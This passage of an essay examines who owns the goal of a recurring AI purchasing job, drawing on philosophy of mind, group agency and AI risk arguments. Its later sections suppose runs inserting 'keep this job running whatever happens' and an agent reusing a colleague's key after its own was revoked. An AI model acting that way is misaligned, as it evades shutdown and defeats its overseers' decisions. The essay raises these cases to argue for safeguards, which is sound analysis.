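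Dennett also rejects the contrast that the answer rests on. He argues that if you memorize your shopping list instead of writing it down, whatever stores the items in your brain has exactly the same status as the ink on the paper. Many philosophers hold instead that human thoughts have a meaning that no tool's states have. But if Dennett is right, the fact that the price check got its goal from somebody else doesn't show that it has no goal.

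### Each instance in turn

The employee may be asleep when an instance places an order, so perhaps the goal belongs to the instance. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on the two together. An instance of the price check plausibly meets all three conditions for about a minute. The next instance then takes up the same goal.

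Philosophers dispute whether language models have such states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for them in a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Chalmers takes a cautious middle position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holding that people who talk to a language model are dealing with a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He ties this quasi-agent to one thread of conversation and its memory, rather than identifying it with the abstract model or the hardware.

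This view has an odd result for scheduled jobs. If each run of the price check starts a new session, a month of runs produces 720 threads and so 720 quasi-agents. The Moltbook agents that Wilson and colleagues studied each stayed in one session through about 400 timer firings, which would make each of them a single quasi-agent for the week. A scheduler setting can therefore change the number of quasi-agents from hundreds to one, while the employee sees much the same orders arrive.

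*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues against tying the individual to the thread. It also rejects the claim, which it attributes to Birch, that the lasting character in a conversation is an illusion. It argues that parts of the model called attention heads carry information forward from word to word, and so link the stages of a conversation more richly than the transcript could. Whether or not this is true of conversations, isolated runs of the price check have no such link, because only text passes between them.

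The main weakness of this answer is that it explains each order but not why 720 instances that never meet all work towards the same result. Explaining that requires mentioning the stored sentence and the timer, which are not part of any instance. If only instances have goals, the price check involves hundreds of short-lived goals with similar content, and none that persists.

### The text, the timer and the model together

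Perhaps the whole arrangement has the goal. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he learns. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. They add that people keep their beliefs while they sleep, and that Otto keeps his while he showers without the notebook. By the same reasoning, the price check's goal would persist through the 59 idle minutes in each hour.

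Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily access the information, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether the last is necessary. The stored instruction largely fits this list. Every run loads it, and the instance doesn't have to search for it and normally accepts it as its assignment, but the conscious endorsement came from the employee.

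But Otto is the same person throughout. He consults his notebook repeatedly, in all sorts of situations, and Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less willing to credit him with a standing belief if he consulted a book only once. In the price check, the notebook lasts, but each of the 720 instances consults it exactly once. Clark and Chalmers extend the mind of a continuing person, and the price check has no continuing reader whose mind could be extended. They also argue mainly about belief, and mention desire only in an aside about a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals.

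According to theories of group agency, a group can be an agent without a permanent person at its centre. A company can keep the same purchasing policy even as all its buyers are replaced. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises the argument of a 2011 book by List and Philip Pettit, who set out the requirements for agency and argue that companies, churches and governments can meet them. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, an engineering proposal, similarly locates a lasting AI agent in its identity, memory and code rather than in the model, though the model still shapes how the agent behaves.

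List doesn't count every collection of parts as an agent. Pedestrians on the same street are not one, and neither are villagers who cooperate on a shared project. List's argument applies only where nobody can make sense of the collective's behaviour without treating it as an agent. The price check as originally worded doesn't meet that standard, because the timer and the employee's instruction already explain every order.

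The looser instruction, "keep us supplied as cheaply as you can", comes closer. Suppose run 400 moves to a second supplier, run 430 notes that this supplier delivers late, and run 431 splits the orders between the two. Saying that the system is trying to keep the warehouse stocked explains this much more simply than listing what each instance read and did, and it also covers what the system will probably do next.

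Even so, this system is a group only in a weak sense. A company's buyers can remember why it adopted a policy and can object to it, while the instances have only the latest notes. Anyone who edits the stored instruction changes the goal at once, and the next instance would have no earlier version to compare it with.

### Whatever the goal helps to predict

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. One can work from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third way, the "intentional stance", is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's account, anything that this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, so there is no need to search for their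 owner inside the machinery.

Dennett himself points out that crediting a lectern with a desire to stay where it is would always give a correct prediction, but not a new one, since everyone already knew the lectern would not move. The original price check is much like the alarm clock, because anyone who knows its schedule and price limit can predict its orders from its design, without assuming it wants anything.

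The looser version resembles another of his examples. He starts with a simple thermostat and improves it by adding ways to detect that people are cold, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each improvement, it becomes harder to imagine the device doing any other job, and more natural to credit it with beliefs about heat and this room. No single improvement creates the beliefs. Similarly, someone who knows that the purchasing agent is trying to get cheap parts could predict that it will abandon a bankrupt supplier and order by email if the web form breaks, without knowing which model it uses or how its notes are organised.

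But good predictions don't show whose goal it is, because they would be just as good if one ascribed the goal to the company, the purchasing department or the scheduled job. The stance also fits poorly once the company drops the product, since a rational agent that knew this would stop ordering. Dennett's rule is to credit a system only with facts that its experience has made available, so ignorance could explain why the price check keeps ordering at first. It would not explain why an instance that had read the cancellation notice ordered anyway.

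People also take the intentional stance readily, whether or not it predicts well. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. Participants who had set up the timers themselves still experienced the agents as making their own choices. This is good evidence about how such agents seem to their users, but the study did not compare users' predictions with what the agents did.

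### What somebody would have to remove

The four answers can be compared by asking what must be removed to end the pursuit. If the ten o'clock instance crashes, the eleven o'clock instance continues the job. If the vendor replaces the model, the job continues with somewhat different judgement. If the employee leaves, it continues as long as its key works. It ends when somebody deletes the stored instruction and its schedule, even if the model, the company and the employee are still there.

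For the original price check, this supports the view that the goal belongs to the employee or the company, and that the text transmits it. The pursuit depends most on the text, but a sentence in a database is no more an agent than a note on a fridge. In the looser version, the notes that successive runs write and act on also carry part of the goal. Nobody at the company chose the second supplier or the split orders, so it makes more sense there to attribute the purchasing strategy to the system as a whole.

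### What a lasting agent would add

Even if a chain of instances can share a goal, a lasting agent might still handle the goal better. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that agents need plans because thinking takes time and the world changes in the meantime. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can stop asking whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of the day around it.

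A plan can spare an agent the effort of deliberating only if it resists reconsideration. But nobody can foresee everything, so a rational agent must sometimes reopen a plan. In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, a filter screens out options that conflict with existing plans, and an override reopens a plan when certain problems or opportunities appear. The designer has to make the override sensitive enough to catch important changes, but not so sensitive that the agent spends all its time deliberating.

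The price check resists reconsideration as a plan does, but it lacks the override. The stored sentence stays the same because nobody reconsiders it, not because anybody has weighed it against the alternatives. The sentence also leaves out the reason behind the order. According to Bratman and colleagues, an agent that gives up a plan may still have the desire the plan served, which can lead it to look for another way to satisfy that desire. An instance that finds the supplier's website closed has only the instruction to reorder, so it can't tell whether the company needs these parts, any similar parts or nothing at all.

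Fresh instances are badly suited to fixing this by checking on every run whether the job still has a point and deleting it if not. If one run in 1,000 wrongly deleted the job, its chance of surviving 720 runs would be 0.999^720, or about 49 per cent. With one mistake in 100, it would be less than 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that each run's mistakes are independent. Instances with no memory of the answer would ask the question 720 times, whereas a human buyer who settled it on Monday would not reopen it every hour.

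A written record can do much of what the buyer's memory does. The job's note could read: "We need these parts for the spring order. The purchasing manager confirmed this on 3 March. Ask again in June." Later instances would then have the reason for the goal, a settled decision and a date for reopening it. So a lasting agent mostly adds a connection between the goal and its reasons, and a chain of short runs can have that connection if somebody stores it.

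*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that classical AI agents kept their beliefs, desires and intentions in lasting stores and consulted them together whenever they acted. A language model agent is not guaranteed to do this, because its framework might load an instruction but leave the reason for it in another file.

Cloudflare's sample code for a project-managing agent stores a plan with a goal, but not why anyone wants the goal or when to abandon it. Cloudflare points out that the agent can revise the remaining steps if one fails or the requirements change, but the sample code never changes the goal after creating the plan. If a step fails, the plan gets stuck and the goal remains stored. A developer could add a reason and an end condition in two more fields.

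### Which tests the argument for catastrophic risk needs

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power to achieve objectives that people did not intend. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith limits the argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or research. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, a fairly accurate understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people and their surroundings. Since resources and freedom from interference help with many objectives, such a system could have reason to seek power even if nobody trained it to want power.

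Of the four tests, this argument depends most on adjustment, because planning is a strong form of it. It also requires enough constancy for the plan to work. It predicts protection rather than assuming it, because a capable planner would find protection useful. The argument is most worrying for systems that fail the test of release, since those would carry on after people no longer wanted the result. None of the three properties requires an instance to last for any particular length of time.

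The price check has only one property on Carlsmith's list, constancy. The looser version can plan a little, but it would need to understand much more of its situation to see that controlling the company's budget would make the parts easier to buy. A self-funding agent such as sami has money and some freedom, but sami earned very little. Today's orphaned tasks therefore give little direct support to the argument.

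Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenges the picture of AI behind many such arguments by proposing that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might draft plans, another criticise them and a third carry out the step that people choose. Together they could complete long and difficult projects, although none would have the project as its own lasting aim. Drexler argues that such a collection is not equivalent to a single agent maximising some objective.

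The price check, a small example of bounded runs doing a month's work, partly supports Drexler because no instance has any stake in the next one. But Drexler's picture includes people who decide what the services should do and judge the results. An orphaned task still has the bounded runs but no longer has those people, so the work is assigned by a schedule and nobody is there to reject it.

The bounds also constrain the agent less once runs write instructions for later runs. If each instance of the heartbeat agent ends within ten minutes but leaves a revised checklist, the series can continue indefinitely even though every task stays within its limit. To preserve the safety of Drexler's design, something outside the series would have to approve changes to the checklist or end the series.

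### Short runs with distant aims

A series of short-lived instances can pursue a long-term goal, just as a company can pursue a twenty-year project with staff who each stay for three years. The length of a run also doesn't show how far ahead its objective extends. An instance with the right permissions could sign a ten-year supply contract in one minute.

The inference fails most clearly where instances can edit what later instances read. If 1,000 companies each ran a self-editing job every hour for 30 days, there would be 720,000 runs. If one run in 100,000 added the line "keep this job running whatever happens", about seven jobs would acquire it. Nobody has measured the true rate, and a later instance might delete the line. The instance that wrote the line would not have to last, because later instances would read it as part of their instructions.

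Short lives have one safety benefit. Instances that share only stored text have to coordinate through that text, which people can read and delete. This benefit applies only to goals that come from the text. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to think about an AI's self: the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), a single instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or the whole system with its surrounding software. A goal that training had put into the weights would be present in every instance before it read any text, and deleting the checklist would not remove it.

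Carlsmith is mainly concerned with objectives that training produces. Orphaned tasks can't show whether models have such objectives, but they do show that a model wouldn't need long-lived instances to pursue one, provided something kept starting new instances.

### From persistence to resistance

The fact that a task has run for years doesn't mean it would resist being stopped. The price check lasts because a vendor maintains the scheduler and a company pays the bill, and it ends if somebody deletes it. According to the later account, the two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that set up an open-ended relay cancelled it themselves, which suggests that an agent can start something with no set end and still stop it.

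Persistence can lead to resistance when an agent adjusts to obstacles. Suppose the looser version of the price check finds at run 400 that the order system has rejected its key. If the key has simply expired, asking for a new one is sensible. If the company revoked the key to end the job, asking for a new one is harmless but misguided, and using a colleague's key from a shared folder would defeat the company's decision. The instance may see the same error message in either case. It could end up resisting its removal without any concern for its own survival, because it treated the revoked key like an empty shelf at the supplier.

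The company can make that less likely by adding a line to the instruction: "If the system rejects your key, stop and report it." The next instance would probably follow it. If the job can edit its own instructions, a later version might omit the line, so the order system should also refuse every other key that comes from the same job.
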